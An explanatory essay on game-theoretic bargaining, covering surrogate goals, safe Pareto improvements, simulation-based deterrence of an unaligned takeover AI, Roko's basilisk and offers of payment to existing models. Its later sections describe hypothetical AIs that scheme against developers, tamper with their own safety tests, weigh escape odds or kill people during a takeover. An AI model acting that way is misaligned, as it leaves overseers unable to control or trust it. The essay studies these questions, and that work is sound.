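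If an agent's actions depend on what it learns about its opponent, the opponent can influence those actions. Learning more before settling on a policy can therefore weaken an agent's bargaining position. Soto adds that merely thinking about what an opponent is likely to do is a way of learning about it, so an agent may have a reason to stop thinking. An agent also can't avoid the problem by learning everything first and deciding later which facts to act on, because that decision would depend on the facts too. Soto concludes that agents face a basic trade-off between the benefits of learning and the bargaining power that comes from not responding to what they learn.

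Yudkowsky replied that a rational agent should never be afraid of information, unless another agent accepts a loss to punish it specifically for knowing something. An updateless agent responds to new information in the way its past self would have wanted, so it can learn that its opponent has committed to driving straight without having to swerve.

Soto agreed that an updateless agent can learn whatever it likes. But it still has to decide in advance which of its actions may depend on what it learns, and agents with different priors will decide differently. Soto had seen no convincing argument that even very intelligent agents would end up with compatible priors. Greater intelligence makes it easier for an agent to beat a human at Go, but Soto thought bargaining might be more like playing against a copy of itself, where greater intelligence doesn't make winning easier.

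The threat game supports Soto on this point. The proposer and the target can both be updateless without having avoided learning anything. Each follows the policy that is best according to its prior, and together the two policies produce the worst outcome. The target could instead give in at random, slightly less than two times in seven, so that the proposer wouldn't gain by threatening it. But that deters only a proposer that expects it. Against one that has already committed, the target would lose about $36,000 on average. So Yudkowsky seems right that updateless agents needn't fear information, but their policies can still be incompatible.

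*Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve*, an April 2025 post about artificial superintelligence (ASI), originally argued that an agent can resist an opponent's influence by making its own commitment before it simulates the opponent. Within days, the author reported a potentially fatal flaw. The author now claims only that if the two sides' demands overlap slightly, the proposed solution can stop the overlap from leading to disaster.

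### Redirecting a threat at something harmless

If the parties can't be sure of avoiding a clash, they may be able to make it less harmful. A Pareto improvement is a change that makes at least one party better off and nobody worse off. A safe Pareto improvement is a change to how the parties bargain that leaves each of them at least as well off as they would have been without it, however they would have bargained. They can therefore accept it without agreeing on what is fair or on who would have backed down. Oesterheld and Conitzer gave the first formal account in 2022.

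The best-known example is a surrogate goal. A party that adopts one starts to care about something that didn't matter to it before, so that others can threaten that instead of what it already cared about. According to the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Surrogate goals and safe Pareto improvements*, Oesterheld proposed the idea in unpublished work in 2016, and Tobias Baumann coined the term in a blog post the following year.

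Suppose the target in the threat game owns a worthless snow globe. It hires an agent to bargain on its behalf and arranges for the agent to hate the globe being smashed as much as it hates the $50,000 of harm. Smashing the globe would cost the proposer $1,900, slightly less than the $2,000 cost of doing the real harm. Suppose also that the agent gives in to half of all threats of either kind.

| | Threat of real harm | Threat to the snow globe |
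|---|---|---|
| Agent gives in (50%) | Proposer $5,000, target −$1,000 | Proposer $5,000, target −$1,000 |
| Agent refuses (50%) | Proposer −$2,000, target −$50,000 | Proposer −$1,900, target $0 |
| Average | Proposer $1,500, target −$25,500 | Proposer $1,550, target −$500 |

The proposer gains $50 on average by threatening the globe, so it has a reason to switch. The target saves $25,000. Neither has to change its mind about how often the agent should give in, and the same argument works whether the agent gives in to 30 percent of threats or 90 percent.

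Similarly, the parties could bargain exactly as they would have otherwise, but accept the result of a simulated war instead of fighting a real one if they fail to agree. DiGiovanni mentions single combat as a historical precedent. Armies that let two champions fight for them had to be willing to accept the result, just as the target's agent has to take the globe seriously.

### When neither side loses

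The snow globe helps only if the target is as likely to give in to a threat against the globe as to an equally credible threat against what it really values. DiGiovanni calls such a policy "concession-equivalent". If the target's agent secretly knew that the globe was worthless and always refused, the proposer would go back to threatening real harm. Smashing the globe also has to be slightly less bad for the proposer than carrying out the real harm, to make up for the risk that the target isn't really concession-equivalent.

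This discount creates a small risk for the target. With a $2,000 punishment, threats are profitable if the agent gives in more than 28.6 percent of the time, and a $1,900 punishment lowers that threshold to 27.5 percent. If the agent gives in 28 percent of the time, a proposer that would have left the target alone now threatens the globe, and the target loses $280 on average. A $1 discount would make this much less likely.

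A larger danger is that parties who expect to lose less in a clash will bargain harder. Suppose the proposer and the target agree on a fallback for when the proposer threatens regardless and the target always refuses. The proposer will do no harm, and the target will destroy $1,000 of its own money. Both do far better than they would without the fallback, when the proposer would lose $2,000 and the target $50,000. Neither is worse off than if it had backed down, since a target that gives in also loses $1,000 and a proposer that gives up its threat gets nothing. But the proposer can no longer lose anything by threatening regardless, so it may start threatening a target that it would previously have left alone, and that target will be $1,000 poorer.

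The fallback is therefore safe for the target only if the proposer would have made the same threat without it. DiGiovanni discusses two ways to state this condition. Under "participation independence", a party makes the same demands it would have made if the other had declined to take part in the scheme. Under "foreknowledge independence", it makes the same demands it would have made if it had known beforehand that the other would decline. For example, a party might demand 60 percent whether or not the other takes part, but would have demanded only 50 percent if it had known beforehand that the other would decline. That party satisfies participation independence but not foreknowledge independence. Researchers haven't settled whether foreknowledge independence is necessary.

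The order of events may matter for the same reason. If the target decides how hard to bargain after it has deflected all threats onto the globe, it has nothing real to lose and may become reckless. But if it first hands the bargaining to an agent that cares about the globe, that agent has as much to lose as the target had. Some researchers therefore think the target has to adopt a surrogate goal before it makes any other bargaining commitment.

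Parties may fail to agree on a change that would benefit them all if each prefers a different one. DiGiovanni and colleagues showed in 2024 that, under certain assumptions, each party will prefer to take part anyway, and none will end up worse off than if it had fully conceded to the others' demands. They assume that the parties commit simultaneously, can verify how each other's programs would have responded to different programs, and expect those who decline to take part not to bargain harder against those who do. According to DiGiovanni's 2026 agenda, unpublished work suggests that the main argument doesn't need simultaneous commitments, but the other assumptions need further study. Real opponents could rarely check what someone's policy would have been in a situation that never arose.

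### How often safe improvements exist

Sauerberg and Oesterheld (2025), in *Promises Made, Promises Kept*, studied how hard it is to tell whether a safe improvement exists. They found efficient methods for some kinds of commitment and proved that for others the problem is NP-hard, which means that no known method is fast in every case. *Choosing What Game to Play without Selecting Equilibria* (2025) applies the idea of safe improvement to an outsider who must choose which of two games Alice and Bob will play. The outsider can sometimes tell that one game is better without predicting how Alice and Bob would play either.

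Sauerberg and Oesterheld (2026) let the players make binding promises to pay each other. In their version of Chicken, player 1 gains slightly more from winning than player 2 does. The players agree to write down "dare" or "swerve" instead of driving, and then to carry out whatever actions and payments produce the payoffs in the right-hand column.

| What the players choose | Original payoffs (player 1, player 2) | New payoffs |
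|---|---|---|
| Both dare | −9, −9 | −6, −9 |
| Only player 1 dares | 6, 1 | 6, 1 |
| Only player 2 dares | 1, 5 | 2, 5 |
| Both swerve | 3, 3 | 3.6, 3 |

For instance, if only player 2 writes "dare", player 1 is the one who actually dares, gets 6, and pays 4 of it to player 2. Player 1 ends up with 2 and player 2 with 5, so player 1 is better off than in the original game and player 2 is no worse off.

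The new payoffs for player 1 are 0.8 times the old ones plus 1.2. Rescaling a player's payoffs like this doesn't change which risks are worth taking, so a player who would have dared in the original game should write "dare" now. The argument assumes that people play games with the same structure in the same way. That is reasonable for careful reasoners, though real people might be bolder when the worst result is −6 instead of −9.

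Player 2 gains nothing from this deal. Player 1 could offer player 2 a fee for agreeing, but would then end up with less than 6 after winning, so the deal would no longer be safe. Such one-sided deals are common. Sauerberg and Oesterheld generated 50,000 random games for each of seven sizes and looked for safe improvements. When the players could pay each other, 46 percent of the games had one, compared with 9 percent when they couldn't. In 71 percent of the games that had one, only one player could gain. In 8 percent of all games, both players could gain but preferred different improvements, so they would have to bargain over which to adopt.

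If winning is worth 5 to either player, no system of payments between the two is a safe improvement, because every outcome except a crash already gives them the maximum total of 6. Sauerberg and Oesterheld suggest involving an outsider. The players promise always to act so that their total is 6 and, if both write "dare", to pay the outsider 24, which leaves each with −9, the same as in a crash. They sell this promise in advance and split the price. In one equilibrium of the game, each player dares one time in six, so both dare one time in 36. The promise is therefore worth 24/36, or two-thirds of a unit, and each player gains a third of a unit. Unlike the players, the outsider is taking an ordinary gamble and needs to estimate how likely both are to write "dare".

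Oesterheld has also questioned a more basic assumption of all these schemes, that the parties should start from their usual way of bargaining. A safe improvement on that can still leave one of them worse off than a quite different strategy would. For example, a target that always refuses, and that faces only proposers who threaten when doing so benefits them, already loses nothing, so it has no reason to adopt a safe improvement such as buying a snow globe.

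## Bargaining with a future AI over survival or revival

A few writers have seriously proposed bargains similar to the imaginary revival example. They fear that people will build an unaligned AI, meaning one whose goals differ from those its makers intended, and that it will take over the world and kill everyone. People couldn't force such an AI to spare them, but perhaps someone could give it a reason to. Other writers have worried that a future AI might extort help from people alive today. Researchers have also begun to make offers to existing AI systems.

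These schemes give the target a reason to cooperate only if someone can see its choice or predict it better than chance, and the reward or punishment depends on that observation or prediction. The proposer must also gain something by setting the condition, and the target must have reason to expect the proposer to deliver the reward or punishment.

### An AI that can't tell whether it is real

In 2007, Rolf Nelson suggested on a mailing list that people could deter a rogue AI with a promise. He imagined that in 2040 people would create either a friendly AI or a rogue one whose only goal was to finish a long calculation, and which would turn the whole Earth into computing hardware to do so. Someone who expects to be alive then announces a plan today. If the friendly AI comes first, he will ask it to build a copy of the rogue AI, with all the beliefs and observations the rogue AI would have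 had, and run the copy until it is about to decide what to do with humanity. He will let the copy finish its calculation if it spares people, and switch it off before then if it chooses to destroy them. A real rogue AI that had read about the plan couldn't be sure that it wasn't the copy.

The AI can have reason to cooperate even if it thinks it is unlikely to be in such a simulation. Nelson's blog post *Adam Elga on deterrence* (2007) and the posts around it give the example of an AI that can get 99.9 percent as much reward if it leaves people their autonomy. It should do so if it thinks there is more than a one in a thousand chance that it is in such a simulation. The philosopher Adam Elga had described a similar case with a human villain in 2004. He concluded, with some discomfort, that the villain should let himself be deterred.

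Nelson also proposed an "Open Promise", whose terms would be worked out later. After people have safely built advanced AI, they would ask it which promise would have done the most good, and then keep that promise as if they had made it. He limited what they would give up to about a hundred-thousandth of their resources. In return, he wanted humanity's prospects to improve by at least the same proportion, for example by lowering the chance of its destruction from 50 percent to under 49.9995 percent.

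Nelson listed several things that could make an AI immune to the plan. It might destroy the world before it considers that it might be in a simulation, or its makers might build in the assumption that its world is real. It might care only about things outside any simulation, or have a goal of never letting anyone manipulate it. He thought the plan was unlikely to succeed, but likely enough to be worth trying.

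A commenter on a later discussion of the plan added that a rogue AI could rewrite itself to ignore such promises before it looked at the outside world. Its simulated copy would do the same, and the simulators would find that their promise had no effect. If the simulators would switch the copy off anyway, the AI has a reason not to rewrite itself, so the two sides are in a commitment race.

### Ten planets for one

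David Matolcsi developed the idea in *You can, in fact, bamboozle an unaligned AI into sparing your life* (2024). He supposes that people somewhere build an AI that shares their values and go on to control a large part of the universe. They use a small fraction of it to simulate societies that are about to build advanced AI. The simulations must fool an AI that is barely smart enough to take over the world.

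When an unaligned AI takes over one of these simulated worlds, the simulators watch what it does. They want it to prevent anyone from building a dangerous rival, and otherwise to leave people unharmed. Then, before it becomes smart enough to find out whether it is in a simulation, it must rewrite its own code so that it will let people live freely on Earth for at least a billion years. If it complies, the simulators give it ten real planets to use as it likes, provided it doesn't torture anyone. If it doesn't comply, it can expect at best a server to run on.

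The usual example of an AI with pointless goals is one that wants to make as many paperclips as possible. By sparing people, such an AI loses one planet if its world is real and gains ten if its world is a simulation. So it should spare them if it thinks its chance of being in such a simulation is above 1 in 11, or about 9 percent.

Matolcsi would reduce the ten planets in proportion to how many people the AI killed while taking over. He would still give it two planets if it killed everyone but preserved their minds and ran them in a virtual world, as long as his advisers assured him that the copies were conscious in the same way. He would offer different terms to an AI that mainly wanted to survive. Its survival would be certain if it handed power to a successor that shared human values, 50 percent likely if it only spared people, and at most 25 percent likely if it harmed them needlessly.

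This meets the prediction requirement because the simulators see what the simulated AI does, and a real AI that reasons the same way will do the same. If the AI follows CDT and thinks it may be in a simulation, it has an ordinary causal reason to spare people. If it follows FDT and also cares about paperclips in other worlds, it can reason that its decision determines what accurate models of it do there, and so how many planets the survivors hand over. People call this second kind of bargain acausal trade because neither side can causally affect the other.

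Nate Soares, one of the developers of FDT, thinks the number of simulations is irrelevant to the argument. An AI that cares about the total number of paperclips should consider only how many the survivors will make in return. Matolcsi agrees about that kind of AI, but suspects that the first AI to take over may be closer to a follower of CDT. Giving an AI ten planets in each of a million simulations takes only slightly more resources than giving it ten million planets in one, and it might also persuade an AI that decides based only on how likely it is to be in a simulation.

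### When an AI would have no reason to pay

Soares argued in 2022 that people shouldn't expect FDT to make an AI generous. A follower of FDT would take both of Newcomb's boxes if the predictor filled the opaque one regardless of what it predicted. Soares thinks people who build an AI without knowing how it will treat them are in that predictor's position, because they have already given the AI everything it needs and nothing it does later can change that.

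Suppose people have an AI locked up and offer to release it in return for half the universe. The AI is in much the same position as Parfit's hitchhiker. Let a be the chance that they release it if it will keep the bargain, and b the chance that they release it if it will cheat. Keeping the bargain is worth half a universe to the AI and cheating a whole one, so it keeps the bargain only if a is more than twice b. Suppose people look at its code, can't follow most of it, and release it because they think a 50 percent chance of half the universe is better than they will get from the next AI. Their decision doesn't depend on whether this AI will cheat, so a equals b and it cheats. Soares adds that people who could read an AI's mind well enough to avoid this mistake could probably build a friendly one instead.

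He also considers people who plan to use their half of the universe to simulate the AI and reward its copies. If they would give the copies 1 percent of the universe, the AI gets 51 percent by keeping the bargain and 100 percent by cheating. The reward can't make up for the loss because it comes out of the half the AI would give up.

Matolcsi accepts both arguments but thinks they don't apply to his proposal. His proposers live in worlds where people succeeded, so they can offer resources that the AI doesn't have and use their own superintelligence to predict it. They also offer more than one planet in exchange for one.

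Soares also objects that a follower of FDT ignores threats, so nobody can influence it by creating copies of it just to disappoint them. Whether this applies to Nelson's plan depends on what the AI wants. An AI that only wants its calculation done somewhere is no worse off when a copy that wouldn't otherwise have existed fails to finish it. But an AI that cares about how its copies fare on average would prefer that nobody made the copies that get switched off, so Nelson is threatening it by the ignored-demand test. To avoid threatening anyone, Matolcsi wants every AI that the survivors simulate to end up glad that it existed, even if it refuses the deal.

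### Whether the survivors could afford it

By sparing people, the AI may give up much more than one planet. The quickest way to start colonizing space might be to turn the Earth into a factory, and every year of delay puts some galaxies permanently out of reach. Matolcsi cites the philosopher Toby Ord's estimate that a year's delay loses one part in 5 billion of the reachable universe. If alien civilizations are expanding toward us, he puts the loss at no more than one part in 100 million.

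Suppose the loss is one part in 100 million, and the AI values resources in proportion to their amount wherever they are. If people keep control in a fraction p of the relevant worlds, the survivors have to make up for the AI's losses in the other 1 − p, so they must offer more than (1 − p) / p hundred-millionths of what they have.

| Worlds where people keep control | Share of their resources they must pay |
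|---|---|
| 50% | 1 part in 100 million |
| 10% | About 1 part in 11 million |
| 0.1% | About 1 part in 100,000 |
| 1 in a billion | 10 times everything they have |

Matolcsi thinks enough people care about their friends and families to raise about one part in 10 million. That would be sufficient if people keep control in slightly more than 9 percent of worlds. Nelson's limit of one part in 100,000 would be sufficient if they keep control in about 0.1 percent of worlds.

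Soares doubts that the fraction is nearly that high. The participants in this debate mostly assume that quantum events split history into branches, all of them real. Soares points out that someone who gives humanity a 20 percent chance may think that it survives in either nearly all the branches that start from today or nearly none, without knowing which, so her 20 percent needn't be the share of branches in which it survives. If survival would take 75 lucky quantum coin flips, humanity survives in only one branch in 38 billion trillion. Even if the survivors gave up everything, they could then hardly get a single star for the people in the other branches.

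Matolcsi and Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at Redwood Research, replied with an argument about Soares's own career. If his work lowers the risk of an AI takeover by even one part in 10 billion, then a single quantum fluctuation before his birth could have changed humanity's chances by at least that much, because a different child might have been born. That is trillions of times more than the figure for 75 coin flips. Soares agreed that 75 flips would very likely be enough if they had happened fifty years ago. He guessed that they wouldn't be enough starting from today, though he hadn't thought about it in detail. He had meant the 75-flip figure mainly for people who wait until an AI's factories are already advancing on them.

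Going back further in time also has a drawback, because the earlier a surviving branch split off from ours, the less its people resemble us and the more lost populations they have to consider. Soares also expects competition, since an AI in another branch might offer its own resources for the same planet and the survivors would have to outbid it. Matolcsi answers a similar objection, that a victorious AI could run its own simulations to reward ruthlessness, by pointing out that the reward is what takes up the resources. Some people would give up many planets to save one Earth, whereas an AI that values every planet equally would never give up more than one planet's worth of resources to gain a planet.

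Greenblatt thinks the survivors needn't be human. He guesses that evolved species control about half of all resources, and that many of them would spend some of their resources to rescue others, out of kindness or because they would have wanted the same insurance. In an example Soares worked through, one civilization in a thousand survives, each survivor contributes a millionth of its resources, and the AIs charge a thousand times the basic price to cover distance, fees and rival offers. Each lost civilization then gets a trillionth of a universe.

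That is roughly a trillion star systems by Soares's figures, but at Ord's rate it would compensate an AI for less than two days of delay. If clearing people off the Earth saved the AI more time than that, it would do better to refuse.

The AI might then prefer reviving people to sparing them. A commenter on Matolcsi's post suggests that it could quickly scan people's brains, use the Earth as it liked, and bring them back a few years later. Storing the scans would take hardly any time or material, so even a small offer could be enough. Soares thinks we are more likely to be revived by aliens than rescued by our own distant relatives. An AI might keep the scans in case it met aliens who wanted to buy them, and kind aliens might give the people somewhere to live. He doesn't count this as a bargain we make, since it depends on the charity of strangers, and he warns that the buyers might not be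 kind. Anyone who thinks the revived people wouldn't be the ones who died would have to offer the AI more, enough for it to leave people alive.

### Whether the survivors would pay

The survivors owe nothing until they have already survived. By then, giving up planets won't help them, and they know which kind of world they live in. Those who follow causal decision theory (CDT) would therefore keep their planets, unless they cared about people in other worlds and wrongly thought they could still affect them. Updateless survivors might give planets up, because before they knew the outcome, they would have wanted winners to rescue losers.

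Even then, the trade has to be worth making. Matolcsi admits that giving up ten happy planets in one world to save one in another is a bad deal if happy planets are equally good in both. He still favors it because he doesn't want his friends and their children to die, and doesn't think extra planets full of happy strangers would make up for their deaths. He expects at least some survivors to feel the same way and to give up part of their own share.

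Matolcsi also worried that, a million years after surviving, he might no longer see why he should spend ten planets on this, so he wanted to commit himself in advance. A commenter replied that this was only one person yelling at another, like a child who swears to spend all his money on comic books when he grows up. Matolcsi thought a rich adult might well keep such a promise if it cost him only a hundred-millionth of his money. The commenter doubted that people in the distant future would feel they owed anything to their former selves.

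Another commenter thought Matolcsi should promise only to consider the scheme carefully, because committing to deals with unknown parties could be dangerous. Matolcsi eventually proposed a qualified promise to go ahead if no serious new drawbacks emerged and the trade-off still looked about the same. Greenblatt doubted that any commitment was needed, because an AI advanced enough to take part could try to predict what survivors would do, and a vow made in 2024 would be only a small part of its evidence.

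The promise also does little to protect people while an AI is taking over. An AI would risk losing a few of its ten planets for a better chance at a universe if using nuclear weapons made it even slightly more likely to win. Matolcsi therefore thinks a takeover could easily kill billions of people even if his argument is correct.

### Roko's basilisk

In July 2010, Roko Mijic described a much less friendly bargain on LessWrong. A future superintelligence, though otherwise benevolent, might punish people who had known it could exist but hadn't worked to create it. It would do this so that people who foresaw the punishment would help build it sooner. Only those who had heard of the idea would be at risk, so the scenario got its name from the basilisk, a mythical creature whose look kills. The post mentioned that someone had already had nightmares about the idea. Yudkowsky deleted the post and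 banned the topic from the site for five years.

Here the AI is the proposer and people alive now are the targets. The AI wouldn't need to predict whether they would help, because it could check the historical record. But since it doesn't exist yet, its threat can reach them only if they predict it, and they would have to predict it well enough to tell an AI that would punish them from one that wouldn't.

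Suppose help is worth V to the AI and punishing someone costs it K. Let a be the chance that a person helps if the AI's policy is to punish, and b the chance that the person helps if its policy is not to. Punishing is the better policy only if

(a − b) × V > (1 − a) × K.

People today can't examine the code of an AI that nobody has written, so what they imagine about it doesn't depend on whether it will punish anyone. Therefore a equals b and the left side is zero, which makes punishing pure waste, however valuable the help was. This holds for an updateless AI as well as for one that follows CDT.

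*Worrying less about acausal extortion* reproduces a 2014 statement in which Yudkowsky made a similar argument about the basilisk. He pointed out that the best outcome for the AI would be for people to believe the threat without it having to carry it out. The AI would have a reason to follow through only if people knew in great detail how it makes decisions, and he thought nobody on Earth knew enough to get themselves blackmailed this way even if they tried. He didn't want to rely on the more obvious objection, that punishing people once the AI exists uses up resources and can't change the past, because it assumes CDT and his own theory rejects that way of reasoning.

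So the punishment can't depend on an accurate prediction, and without that the AI gains nothing by threatening people and has no reason to keep its word. Even if the punishment is so terrible that a tiny chance of it matters, giving in may not prevent it. The false alarm rule favors giving in to a threat of endless torture at almost any false alarm rate, but it assumes that giving in prevents the harm. Someone who helps to build one imagined AI might equally be offending another that punishes people for helping, and without evidence about which is more likely, she can't make herself safer by helping. People have made the same reply to Pascal's wager, the argument that one should believe in God because the possible reward is infinite.

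*Worrying less about acausal extortion*, written by a LessWrong moderator, reports that about once a month a new user arrives on the site frightened of the basilisk or something like it. The post argues that a human who vaguely imagines an AI isn't simulating it in enough detail to make a deal with it, and that further worrying can't help. If such threats did work on people who thought hard about them, thinking hard would be the wrong response.

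One commenter there agrees that extortion between humans and AIs probably doesn't work, but worries that this will stop being reassuring once advanced AIs exist, whether or not they share our values. An AI acting for people could be a target even if people can't be, because it might be able to predict a distant extortionist accurately. That would give the extortionist a reason to follow through. Whether it did would depend on the two sides' policies, as in any other case where both can predict and commit. The commenter thinks that understanding this properly will require solving philosophical problems that people probably won't solve soon without help from advanced AI.

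### Offering payment to existing AI systems

Some researchers want to try ordinary bargains with existing or near-future AI systems. Transformer's *Making deals with AI sounds crazy. Is it?* describes a developer who suspects that a model is secretly working against it, and offers the model money or computing time for working in good faith or revealing its disloyalty. The model might, for instance, admit that it has spent weeks altering the code of its own safety tests. MacAskill has suggested that a misaligned AI might prefer a deal to attempting a takeover. Peter Salib, a law professor at the University of Houston, argues that an AI with no way to cooperate has only uncooperative options.

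If the developer can check the evidence before it pays, CDT, EDT and FDT all give the same advice, as they do whenever a proposer sees the help before paying for it. A language model that takes both boxes in Newcomb's problem would therefore have as much reason to accept the offer as one that takes a single box, so a model's answer to that problem is a poor guide to whether it would accept. Its decision theory would matter much more in a bargain like Matolcsi's, where the reward may lie in a world the model can't affect. It would also matter if the developer wanted something it could never check and paid according to a forecast.

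Greenblatt and Kyle Fish, who leads work on model welfare at Anthropic, tested a real offer by giving Claude 3 Opus, an Anthropic language model, a chance to object to tasks it didn't want to do instead of lying to the experimenters. In some versions, an objection could also earn up to $4,000 for causes the model chose. According to Transformer, the model took the deal more than 75 percent of the time, and the researchers donated $4,000. But the money made no more difference than a chance to take its objections directly to Fish. The result suggests that offering a model a way to object can change what it does, but gives no evidence that payment adds anything.

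A model also has good reason to distrust an offer. Researchers routinely put models in invented situations to see how they behave, and offering a reward for a confession would be a good way to trap one. Suppose a model expects that confessing will lead its developer to retrain it, and that only one offer in 20 is genuine. The reward would then have to be worth more than 20 times what the model would lose by confessing. Each fake offer that models learn about increases the reward needed to make a real offer worth accepting.

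Lukas Finnveden, Mia Taylor and Max Dalton have proposed that AI companies adopt formal honesty policies. A company would attach a special "honest" tag to real situations and genuine offers, and would compensate models that it had deceived for a safety test. It could still use invented situations without the tag, whereas a ban on all deception would rule out many of its tests. Models could trust the tag only if the company never put it on a lie, so the company would have to value its reputation more than anything it could learn by cheating once. Everyone Transformer interviewed also recommended regular experiments in which people make offers to AIs and then pay. Salib would go further and let AIs own property and make contracts, as corporations do. Alexa Pan, who studies such deals at Redwood Research, thinks those rights would help but aren't strictly necessary.

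It isn't clear what a developer should offer, or to whom. There are anecdotes about Claude models using spare computing time to draw fractals, but nobody knows whether they would give anything up for the chance to do so. Pan argues that a model needn't have feelings for a deal to work, as long as it changes its behavior in response to the offer. But a deal with a model in one conversation may not bind the same model in another, and a reward given in one conversation may mean nothing to the model in the other.

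How much the developer must offer also depends on what the model could get without a deal. If the model thinks it has a 20 percent chance of escaping with everything it wants, an offer has to be worth more to it than that chance. If better security cuts the chance to 1 percent, the developer can offer about a twentieth as much. Salib points out that even a deal that goes as planned may be bad for the model, because its developer may alter it or refuse to release it once it has confessed.

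Generous rewards can also encourage scheming. Transformer gives the example of a developer that offers $5,000 for each piece of evidence a model provides of its own past scheming. A model could then scheme, avoid getting caught, and save the evidence to sell. The developer would be creating more of what it was paying to stop, like the couples who pay photographers to suppress pictures. It could pay only for scheming from before it announced the offer, but later models might then scheme in the hope of another offer.
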